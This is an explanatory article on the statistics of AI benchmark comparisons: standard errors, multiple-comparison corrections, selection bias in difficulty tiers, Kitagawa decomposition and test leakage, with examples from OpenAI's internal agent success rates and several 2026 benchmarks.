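A gain is the difference between two scores, and if their errors are independent, the squares of their standard errors add. With 100 tasks per slice and a standard error of 5 points on each score, the standard error of the gain is √(5² + 5²) = 7.1 points. Comparing the gains of two slices means subtracting one from the other, which raises the standard error to √(7.1² + 7.1²) = 10 points. One gain then has to exceed the other by about 20 points for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

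Upgrade B's 24-point gain on hard bug fixing is 3.5 standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. Upgrade A's 6-point gain isn't significant in any of the four cells. A developer who listed only the significant cells would report that B improved one kind of task and A improved nothing, although both raised the average by the same amount.

The formula also assumes that the tasks are unrelated. MGSM, the arithmetic test, repeats the same 250 problems in each language, so a model that misunderstands one problem may fail it ten times. When Miller accounted for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error rose from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, the standard error tripled. The formula could also understate the error for a slice of 100 bugs from only five software projects.

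### Counting wins and losses

Two models usually take the same test, and they tend to find the same tasks easy. Comparing them task by task removes much of the luck in which tasks the builders collected. Suppose these are the results behind Upgrade A's rise from 40% to 46% on hard bug fixing:

| | Upgrade solves | Upgrade fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Current model solves** | 38 | 2 |
| **Current model fails** | 8 | 52 |

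The upgrade won 8 tasks and lost 2, and the other 90 came out the same. If w is the share of tasks won and l the share lost, the gain is w − l and its standard error is

SE = √((w + l − (w − l)²)/n)

This gives √((0.10 − 0.0036)/100) = 3.1 points, compared with 7.0 if we ignore the pairing. The gain is now nearly two standard errors. With only ten changed results, an exact test is safer than the formula. A fair coin tossed ten times splits 8 to 2 or more unevenly about 11% of the time, so the evidence for a real gain is suggestive but not strong.

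Pairing reduces the standard error less when more results change. If the upgrade had won 23 tasks and lost 17, the gain would still be 6 points, but its standard error would be 6.3 points. Developers should therefore publish the wins and losses in each slice. The losses also show how much an upgrade broke. Miller recommends publishing the paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the models' scores.

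### More tasks or more runs

Miller also calculates that, under fairly typical assumptions, a test needs about 970 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference between two models. Detecting a 3-point difference between the gains of two slices would take twice as many questions in each slice, because the variance doubles.

Running each task several times and averaging the results is a cheaper way to gain precision, but no number of reruns will remove the error that comes from the choice of tasks. Under another of Miller's sets of assumptions, a 100-task slice run once has an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of about 19 points. With ten runs of every task, it has the same chance of detecting a gain of about 11 points.

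Later work on agents suggests that a single run is poor evidence for a small gain. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, using three models and two kinds of supporting software. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run chosen. They recommend running each task several times and calculating beforehand how many runs are needed to detect the expected gain.

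Slice scores are less stable than totals. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on making programs faster, agents' overall scores had standard deviations of 0.6 to 3.9 points between runs, while the same agent's reward on the same task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a single run in which one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and one task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Without repeated runs, nobody could tell whether that task's result would recur.

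### Testing twenty slices at once

A test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. If a report covers 20 independent slices and the new model is no better or worse on any of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. With 100 tasks per slice and a standard error of 7.1 points, the largest apparent gain among the 20 slices will average about 13 points, so a launch announcement that leads with the most improved slice could be reporting a gain due only to chance.

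The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of slices. With 20 slices, each one has to pass at 0.25%, which raises the gain needed from 14 points to 21. Upgrade B's gain would still pass, but many real gains would not.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among the slices reported as changed, rather than the chance of any false finding. An evaluator sorts the slices' p-values (the probability of a result at least that extreme if nothing had changed) from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on, and reports every slice up to the last one that passes. If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%, the evaluator reports three slices with this procedure and one with Bonferroni.

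An evaluator who names a slice in advance doesn't need to correct for multiple comparisons on that slice. If Upgrade B's developer recorded before the test that training had targeted hard bug fixing, the evaluator can test that slice at the ordinary 5% level and apply the correction only to the others. An evaluator with no prediction can search for interesting slices in half the tasks and test them on the other half, much as Zeng and colleagues did to check models' weaknesses. These precautions matter most when a program generates the slices. With the 332 skill-slices of Moayeri and colleagues, a 5% test would flag about 17 by chance even if two models were identical.

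### Shrinking small slices toward the mean

Corrections help to decide whether a slice changed, but a buyer also wants to know by how much, and the most impressive gains are usually overestimates. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving each slice's gain towards the average gain, and it moves noisy slices further:

estimated gain = average gain + B × (observed gain − average gain), where B = V/(V + SE²)

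V is the variance of the true gains across slices. Suppose 20 slices of 100 tasks each gained 6 points on average, and the variance of the observed gains was 75. Chance accounts for about 50 of that (the standard error of 7.1, squared), so V is about 25 and B is 25/75, or one third. A slice with an observed gain of 24 points then has an estimated true gain of 6 + 18/3 = 12 points. If that slice had 1,000 tasks, its SE² would be 5, B would be 0.83, and the estimate would be 21 points.

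Shrinkage works well when the true gains are spread fairly evenly around their average. But Upgrade B had one large gain and no change elsewhere, so shrinkage would remove much of that real gain as if it were luck. An evaluator also can't estimate V reliably from only four cells. Publishing the raw gain next to the shrunken one lets readers who know what the developer was working on judge for themselves.

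### When results decide which tasks count as hard

Sorting tasks into slices by a model's own results biases the slice scores, and adding more tasks doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 1,000 tasks. It fails about 500 on the first run, and the evaluator labels those "hard" and the rest "easy", so the model's score on the hard slice is 0% by definition. On a rerun, it solves about half the tasks in each slice. The hard slice gains about 50 points and the easy slice loses about 50, although the model hasn't changed.

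*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports this pattern in real agents. On tasks whose results varied, recorded successes tended to score lower on reruns and recorded failures tended to score higher. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. Claude Sonnet passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

The bias is small when a model is consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full credit on 42 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and never on the other six. If an evaluator used one run to label the failed tasks "hard" and another to retest them, the score on the hard slice would rise by only about 6 points. Readers need counts of how often each task was passed across repeated runs to judge how far to trust a difficulty tier based on results.

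L2-Bench's hard tier contains the 267 tasks on which the top three models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all scored below 80%. All three averaged above 83% on the full benchmark, so their scores had to be lower on this tier. But the selection did not use the scores of six other models. If the top three had scored low on these tasks only by chance, the other six models' scores would have dropped much less. *L2-Bench* reports average drops of 12.7 points for the three and 12.4 for the six, so the tasks are harder for models in general.

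Chance had little room to affect which tasks were placed in the hard tier, because each score was an average over three runs and differences between tasks accounted for 85% to 92% of the remaining variance. But a task with doubtful criteria could easily end up in that tier, because every model would score low on it. When practitioners marked the experts' own reference answers against the benchmark's criteria, the answers met only 80.9% of them.

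### M-GATE: swings between runs and chosen traps

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests whether models can tell if a sentence contains a grammatical error, in 30 languages. Each language is a slice of 100 sentences, half of them correct. At models' default settings, the best and worst of three runs in a language differed by a median of 22 percentage points. A company choosing a model for Finnish from one such run could easily pick the wrong one.

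Sampling noise can't explain swings that large. Even if a model guessed every answer at random, the best and worst of three runs would typically differ by about 8 points. Something must have shifted many answers together within a run, perhaps a change in how the provider ran the model. In that case, the standard error formula, which treats answers as independent, greatly understates the uncertainty in a single run.

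Burkert and colleagues therefore use temperature 0, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, for their headline scores. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because doing so can change the score itself. Burkert and colleagues compared temperature 0 with the default setting on five models and found them equivalent for four, but DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 3.4 points lower at its default.

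M-GATE also selects its sentences by how models perform on them. Linguists wrote sentences to trick models, and a sentence qualified only if at least two of five models got it wrong. The final set contains the hardest of these. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on this set, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on valid sentences that had not been selected this way. The low scores are therefore poor evidence about how well models catch everyday mistakes, as Burkert and colleagues point out.

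The selection also lowered some developers' scores more than others'. Burkert and colleagues rescored each developer's models using only sentences that would have qualified without that developer's model on the panel. Relative to the rest of the field, Meta's models gained 0.11 and DeepSeek's and xAI's gained 0.07, while Google's and OpenAI's hardly changed. A new Meta model with different weaknesses could therefore appear to improve more than it had.

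### KWBench: would the 44 tasks survive a rerun?

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models recognise the real problem in a business situation, such as a takeover offer whose short deadline reveals that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. On 44 of the 223 tasks, only one of the top eight models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only one to pass 14 of these tasks, and GPT-5.4 was the only one to pass another 10. Maloo concludes that the models have different expertise and that a system should send each task to the model best suited to it.

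If two equally able models each fail at random on tasks they could have passed, they will fail on different tasks, so their successes will overlap less. In *Models Solve Different Tasks*, on the KWBench website, Maloo claims the opposite, that random failures would make the top models' successes overlap heavily, and so argues that the differences in which tasks they solve are "signal, not noise".

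Eight identical models could produce the same count by chance. Suppose each has a one-in-eight chance of passing each of 112 of the tasks. The chance that exactly one model passes a given task is (7/8)⁷ = 39%, so we should expect 44 such tasks. We should also expect 22 tasks that exactly two models pass. Both numbers match the counts in KWBench. If we reran these models, the same model would again be the only one to pass on about two of the 44 tasks. If each model instead got the same result on every run, this would happen on all 44.

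The real number is somewhere in between. Luck can't explain everything, since Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 passed the same 26 tasks, twice the overlap expected if each had passed tasks at random. Maloo also found that Opus was better at spotting conflicts of interest and GPT-5.4 at questions of strategy, though some of those groups contain only a few tasks. The paper is more cautious than the website and says the low overlap doesn't rule out a single ability plus noise.

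Maloo ran every model three times but kept only the run with the best total. The three totals usually differed by only 1 to 3 points, but results on individual tasks can vary between runs even when the total barely changes. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding model had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on a 100-point index, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. Counting how many of KWBench's 44 tasks had the same lone winner in all three runs would largely settle how much of the result is due to chance or selection.

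### Thin top tiers

The hardest tier often has the fewest tasks and the least consistent results. *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and scheduling problems, ran one agent three times. Of the 34 hard tasks, the agent solved 11 at least once but only one in all three runs, and its average score was 14%. Reporting only the best attempt at each task could more than double that score.

METR's time horizon estimates were also imprecise early this year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 19 tasks in the suite took people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

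The interval stretches much further up than down because an evaluator needs failures to locate the point where success drops to 50%. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its enlarged suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. Without enough failures, small choices in the analysis affect the estimate more. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. ErnestScribbler calculated that uncertainty about how long the tasks take people widens the intervals by another 14%.

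The much longer tasks in METR's November update, which Newsroom America describes, extend the top tier, but the lengths of very long tasks are often estimates. Even if we knew the growth rate, the current level would be uncertain. If horizons had doubled every 3.6 months since Opus 4.6 came out in February, a 12-hour horizon would have grown to about 68 hours by November. Starting from the ends of the interval instead gives 30 hours or about 370, which differ by a factor of 12.

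## What caused the gain

Chance and selection can explain many small gains, but not a gain that stays large when the evaluator reruns both models on tasks chosen in advance. A buyer will then want to know the cause, because it determines where else the new model will do better. Upgrade B's 24-point gain on hard bug fixing should help a firm with hard bugs of its own if training made the model better at such bugs, but not if the model had seen the answers.

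A gain in a benchmark score has four common causes. The model may have become better at tasks in general. Its developer may have trained it on one kind of task. Test questions or answers may have leaked into its training data. Or the mix of tasks may have changed, which can raise the average even if the model does no better on any kind of task.

### What each cause predicts

| Cause | Scores by slice | New tasks of the same kind | Other kinds of task |
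|---|---|---|---|
| Broader ability | Rise in most slices | Gain persists | Gain persists |
| Targeted training | Rise mainly in the trained slices | Gain persists | Little gain, unless the skill transfers |
| Leaked test items | Rise wherever items leaked | Gain disappears | No gain |
| Changed task mix | Need not change | No gain if the mix is held fixed | No gain |

Slice scores alone often fit more than one row. Upgrade B looks like the result of training on hard bugs, but leaked bugs could produce the same score. If 40 of the 100 hard bugs had leaked and the model had memorised their fixes, it would solve those 40 and, at its old success rate of 40%, another 24 of the remaining 60, which adds up to Upgrade B's score of 64.

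Leaks can also look like better reasoning. If a tenth of the tasks in every cell leaked and the model then solved all of them, its score would rise from 80% to 82% on easy tasks and from 40% to 46% on hard ones, because it had been failing more of the hard tasks. Someone who saw only the scores might conclude that the model had improved mainly at difficult work.

Broader ability and targeted training are hard to tell apart when a developer trains on many subjects at once, as in Burnham's contingent world. A general improvement can also look narrow if some slices are near their ceiling or do little to separate stronger models from weaker ones.

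The last two columns of the table are therefore more useful than the first, but they require new tests. The exception is a changed task mix, because slice scores and task counts are enough to calculate its effect.

### Splitting a changed average

Demographers faced this problem when comparing death rates. A country with many old people can have more deaths per thousand than a poorer country where people of every age are more likely to die. *Standardization and Control for Confounding in Observational Studies* (2015), a history of such methods, describes how Kitagawa (1955) divided the difference between two overall rates into a part due to differences in the rates at each age and a part due to differences in age structure.

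For a benchmark, let slice i have weight w and score s before the upgrade, and weight w′ and score s′ after it. The slice's contribution to the average changes by w′s′ − ws. There are two equally good ways to split that change:

w′s′ − ws = w(s′ − s) + s′(w′ − w)

w′s′ − ws = w′(s′ − s) + s(w′ − w)

The top line values the better score at the old weight, and the bottom line values it at the new weight. Taking the average of the two lines gives Kitagawa's version:

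w′s′ − ws = ½(w + w′)(s′ − s) + ½(s + s′)(w′ − w)

The sum of the left-hand terms over all slices is the within-slice effect, and the sum of the right-hand terms is the composition effect. The two effects add up exactly to the change in the average.

Suppose success rises from 80% to 82% on easy tasks and from 30% to 32% on hard ones, while the share of easy tasks rises from 50% to 70%. The average rises from 55% to 67%, or 12 points. The within-slice effect is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 2 = 2 points. The composition effect is 81 × 0.2 − 31 × 0.2 = 10 points, so five-sixths of the apparent gain comes from the easier mix of tasks.

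In that example, the old and new weights give the same within-slice effect because both slices gained the same amount. The choice of weights matters when gains are uneven. If easy tasks had risen from 80% to 90% and hard tasks had stayed at 30%, the average would have risen by 17 points. The within-slice effect would be 5 points with the old weights, 7 with the new ones and 6 with Kitagawa's midpoint. *Group-Level Treatment Effect Heterogeneity in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that two-part splits of this kind depend on which group serves as the reference, a problem the midpoint avoids.

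Some researchers prefer to report the ambiguous part, the interaction, separately. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), which studies how exposed job adverts are to AI, uses this three-part split in its main analysis. In the 17-point example, the split would give 5 points from better scores, 10 from the change in mix, and 2 from the interaction, which arises because the slice that improved also grew. The midpoint version divides the interaction equally between the other two parts. The study reached similar conclusions with both versions, and an evaluator can easily check whether the same is true of a benchmark result.

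The split can only correct for recorded properties. If the evaluator in the 12-point example had not recorded difficulty, all 12 points would have looked like better performance. Narrower slices help, but if the tasks within a slice became easier, the resulting score increase still counts as a within-slice gain. Treating difficulty as continuous isn't a safe fix either, because *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025) warns that common extensions of the method to curves can assign a difference to the wrong part.

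### Simpson's paradox

A change in the mix of tasks can even reverse the direction of a result. Suppose a firm gives its old agent 70% easy tasks and 30% hard ones. The agent solves 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones, for an average of 65%. The firm trusts its new agent more, so only 30% of the new agent's tasks are easy. The new agent solves 85% of the easy tasks and 35% of the hard ones, 5 points more on each, but its average is 0.3 × 85% + 0.7 × 35% = 50%, which is 15 points lower than the old agent's.

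This is Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses when the groups are combined. The bug-fixing task used earlier to illustrate the Mantel-Haenszel procedure is another example because developer X's models did better in both ability bands but worse overall.

The paradox cannot arise when both models attempt every task in a fixed benchmark. Each slice then has the same weight for both models, so the change in the average is the weighted sum of the changes in the slice scores. No weight is negative, so if every slice's score rises, the average must rise too.

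That protection is lost if the evaluator drops some attempts, for instance because a model ran out of time or a marker couldn't judge the answer. The two models' scores then cover different tasks, even on a nominally fixed benchmark. The protection is also lost when users decide which tasks each model gets, as they do in nearly all records of real work.

### OpenAI's success rates on its own research

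The best recent example of such records is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, which measures how coding agents perform on tasks that the company's researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, by how long OpenAI estimates the tasks would take a person:

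| Human time | March | October | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 23 | 1.05 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 22 | 1.28 |

The gains are nearly equal in percentage points, but somewhat larger for the longer tasks in log-odds. Which band improved more depends on the scale because neither band's range of scores contains the other's. On either scale, the longer tasks clearly improved too.

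Success varied much more by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users). That gap is 54 points, or 2.4 in log-odds, about twice what either time band gained in seven months. Because these are success rates from a single period, they show that agents were better at some types of work than others, but not that monitoring improved faster.

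OpenAI's 25% figure counts only successes without human intervention, so the other 75% can include tasks that an agent finished with some help. A summary line in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) misreads the figure, saying that agents fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had involved at least one intervention.

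OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so the rise from March to October doesn't by itself show that agents became more capable. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives both stronger models and better choices about what to delegate as possible explanations.

If the success rates of 79% for monitoring and 25% for inference code also applied within the two-to-four-hour band and never changed, moving one task in ten from inference code to monitoring would raise the band's average by 5.4 points. Researchers would have had to shift 43 of every hundred tasks they delegated in this way to produce the whole 23-point rise. That would be a very large change in seven months, though researchers could also have learned to choose easier tasks within each type, or to describe them better.

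The mix shifted somewhat in that direction. In September, OpenAI reported that the use of agents for technical help and for monitoring runs had grown notably between January and August. In January, the dominant category was research and infrastructure code. These figures count the text that agents processed or produced rather than tasks, so they can't serve as weights in a Kitagawa decomposition.

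Researchers were also delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would pull an overall average down. If long tasks had grown from 20% to 60% of the tasks in the two bands, the combined success rate would have risen only 18 points, from 21% to 39%, even though each band gained 22 or 23. Reporting the bands separately avoids that distortion, but it doesn't show whether the tasks within each band became harder or easier.

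The gain could also come from how OpenAI judged success. In September, an AI classifier examined researchers' sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and decided whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI counted only tasks for which the classifier could determine an outcome. If the uncertain outcomes are mostly failures and become more common, the measured success rate will rise even if agents do no better. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so some of these details may not apply to it, and the September and November rates shouldn't be combined into a longer trend.

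Whether a task counts as finished "without human intervention" also depends partly on how closely researchers watch the agents. A researcher running four agents at once has less time to watch each one than a researcher running a single agent. Some tasks that agents could have finished alone in March may have counted as assisted because a researcher stepped in early.

Leaked test items are the least likely cause, because most of these tasks were presumably new when researchers assigned them. Targeted training is quite likely a cause, since OpenAI's stated aim is to build an automated AI researcher. Higher spending may also have helped, and an October agent limited to March's budget might have succeeded less often. EconoTimes reports that the median researcher's daily use of agents, valued at list prices, was $2,400 in October, 62% more than in September. According to OpenAI, that increase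 can reflect more activity, more expensive models, or changes to model behaviour and the software around the models.

Anthropic instead measures the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. According to The Rundown AI, that share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, where leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Because the share is of the company's work rather than of the tasks people chose to delegate, it would tend to fall if staff became choosier about what they gave to Claude, while OpenAI's success rate would rise. A weakness of Anthropic's measure is that it relies partly on ratings by Claude.

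### Naam's comparison with benchmark horizons

OpenAI's figures also suggest that agents manage much shorter tasks at work than on benchmarks. Naam compared the companies' internal horizons with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. The benchmark-based horizons at 80% success were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Naam also compared the internal horizons with the estimated 26.7-hour horizon of the best model available on 1 September. That was 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

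Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, which benchmarks tend to leave out. In an addendum, Naam addresses three objections from critics: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the best basis for the estimates, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some real tasks may be impossible.

The objection about Anthropic applies to the ratios of 133 and 177, because they partly compare developers with one another if an Anthropic model set the September frontier. It barely applies to the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare each model with itself.

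Errors in the index alone probably can't explain a 33-fold gap. If horizons grow tenfold a year while the best index score rises by 14 points, a factor of 33 corresponds to about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress. It is hard to believe that a leading model's score is off by that much. The conversion from index points to hours is less certain, especially for horizons longer than most of the tasks METR has timed.

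Impossible tasks could greatly shorten the 80% horizon. Suppose that 15% of the tasks researchers hand over can't be done as described, because the data are missing or the idea doesn't work. An agent would then have to succeed on 94% of the feasible tasks to succeed on 80% of all tasks. In the earlier example of a model with a 50% horizon of one hour and an 80% horizon of 12 minutes, the 80% horizon would drop to about 2.4 minutes, while the 50% horizon would drop only to about 40 minutes. If more than a fifth of the tasks were impossible, no agent could reach 80% at any task length.

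The two sets of horizons may also measure task length differently. METR times people new to the code, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who already knows the code, a task OpenAI puts at 12 minutes might take one to three and a half hours on METR's scale. This difference and a modest share of impossible tasks could together account for the whole 33-fold gap. Nobody has published the figures needed to check that, so Naam may still be right that messiness is the main cause.

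Naam's other finding, that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, is harder to explain this way, since a constant difference in clocks wouldn't affect growth. But the choice of 80% matters. Taking the middle of each of OpenAI's two time bands and drawing a logistic curve through the two success rates gives a rough horizon for March and another for October:

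| Success rate | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months by this calculation, somewhat slower than METR's latest estimate of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon barely changes. Success rates fell less steeply with task length in October than in March, which would happen if agents were improving but still couldn't do a fixed share of tasks of every length.

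Two rounded percentages are a weak basis for a curve, and the 80% figures are extrapolated far below two hours. If the October rate for the longer band were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Still, the calculation suggests that the same agents can improve quickly in ability and slowly in reliability. The 80% figure, or a stricter one, is the relevant measure for a manager who wants to stop checking an agent's work.

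### Leaked items and chosen variants

Leaks are a much more serious possibility on public tests. *BAITBENCH* (2026) describes three ways a test can influence a model. Items from a common source can end up in both the training data and the test. Test items can be near-duplicates of training items, which a search for identical text won't catch. A developer can also query the same test repeatedly and keep whatever scores best, which doesn't require any test item to enter the training data.

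*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found repeated querying at Chatbot Arena, which let a small group of developers test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. Meta, Google and Amazon were key beneficiaries. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. On the usual rating scale, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win about 64% of votes, compared with 50% for equally rated models. The researchers then submitted multiple variants to the real site and found that this could give a systematic advantage even when the underlying models were identical.

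If the variants are identical, the advantage is entirely luck, so it would disappear on fresh votes and would not be concentrated in any particular slice. If they differ, the developer is selecting for what Arena's voters like, which resembles targeted training even if nobody trained on the votes. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises the related risk that some models have overfitted to the formats and domains popular on the site. Such a model should improve on common Arena requests but not on unusual ones, but so would a model whose developer had improved it for ordinary users. Telling these explanations apart requires results from outside the Arena.

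Developers can look for leaks by comparing their training data with the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes such a check, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. The researchers searched for identical passages, retrieved near-duplicates, and assessed whether tasks overlapped in meaning. The last step matters because paraphrased items can escape a search for matching text, as *BAITBENCH* notes. Test material can also enter the training data through datasets derived from the benchmark. A check like this covers only the training tasks included in it, not data the model was trained on earlier.

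Outsiders who can't see the training data can compare tasks by date. Items published after a model's training ended can't have leaked into it, so a leak should make the model look better on older items. The later items may be harder, however, so the comparison needs another model that couldn't have seen either set. Suppose the current model finished training before anyone wrote either set, and the new model finished between the two:

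| | Earlier tasks | Later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 50% | 45% |
| New model | 70% | 55% |
| **Gain** | **20** | **10** |

The current model's scores suggest that the later tasks are 5 points harder. The new model's score drops by 15 points on them, so 10 points of its gain don't carry over to tasks it couldn't have seen. Leaked items can't explain the remaining 10 points, since those hold up on the later tasks.

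Leaked answers are only one possible cause of the 10-point drop. Training on text from the same period as the earlier tasks would also help a model on those tasks, because the text covers the software versions and popular topics of that time. Targeted training on tasks in an old style would produce the same drop. Evaluators can narrow down the cause by rewriting some of the earlier tasks with new names and numbers. A model should do worse on the rewritten versions if it memorised the answers, but about as well as before if its advantage came from training on text about the period's software.

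### Is faster progress confined to checkable tasks?

The clearest sign of targeted training is progress that speeds up in the subjects developers worked on and not elsewhere. In a study of acceleration, Epoch AI found roughly this pattern. Progress sped up on its general index, METR's time horizons and a mathematics index, but not on WeirdML V2. Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models fitted the three accelerating measures best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

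The pattern fits targeted training well, since developers have explicitly targeted the programming and mathematics that dominate those three measures. But WeirdML V2 also has unusual rules: a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. A model that had become better at using tools on every kind of task would show little of that improvement there.

The slices don't identify the cause, even for the three measures that accelerated. Within the same few months, developers introduced heavier reinforcement learning, more computing power at the time of answering, and models that write out their reasoning. Heavier reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is targeted training, while giving a model longer to think could help with almost anything.

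*AI in 2025*, a review of that year, says it "remains unclear even after two years of trying" whether training on checkable tasks carries over to other work. METR's November results don't settle the question. Models got better at designing evaluations over the year, but Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

OpenAI's internal figures can't settle the question either. The September classifier counted only tasks whose outcome it could establish, so the success rates left out much of the work that is hard to check. High-level planning was also a minimal share of what researchers had agents do. The success rates would therefore look about the same whether agents had become excellent at choosing research directions or had made no progress.

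### What an experiment adds

When several things have changed together, slicing the results doesn't show which one caused the gain. An experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest the same, so any difference too large to be chance must come from that change.

OpenAI could separate the effect of stronger agents from that of better delegation by randomly assigning each new task to the March agent or the October agent. Researchers would have to describe each task before they knew which agent would get it. Both agents would then get the same mix of tasks on average, even in ways nobody had recorded. With 500 tasks for each agent, the difference between their success rates would have a standard error of about 3 points, small enough to show whether most of the 23-point gain came from the agents.

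Rerunning the March tasks with the October agent would take fewer resources and keep the mix of tasks the same. But the solutions to those tasks may since have entered the company's code or the new model's training data, so the rerun could remove the distortion from a changed task mix but introduce one from leaked solutions.

Finding out whether targeted training or a leak caused the gain requires control over the training. Upgrade B's developer could train two more copies of the current model in the same way, one without the extra material on hard bugs and one without any text related to the test. If only one copy fell back to 40%, whatever was left out of that copy caused the gain. The finished upgrade's slice scores would be the same in either case. Repeating the training is extremely expensive for a large model, and a result from a smaller model may not carry over.

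The choice of test tasks matters as much as the choice of training data. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents learn from experience with business tasks, has 24 groups of tasks, each with five for training and five for testing. An agent may improve only by reusing a template if the training tasks demonstrate the exact procedure that the test requires, while a lack of improvement doesn't show that it can't learn if the training tasks are unrelated to the test. *GDPevo* therefore spreads individual rules across the training tasks, recombines them in the test tasks, and specifies in advance what should carry over.

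Outside evaluators rarely have enough access for experiments like these. According to The Rundown AI, METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The interval doesn't cover uncertainty about the cause. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

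A buyer can't retrain a model, but can write new tasks after the new version is released and give the same tasks to both the old and new versions. A gain on those tasks can't come from leaked answers or a change in the mix of tasks. It could still come from either broader ability or targeted training that happened to cover the buyer's kind of work, but the buyer only needs to know which before using the model for other work.
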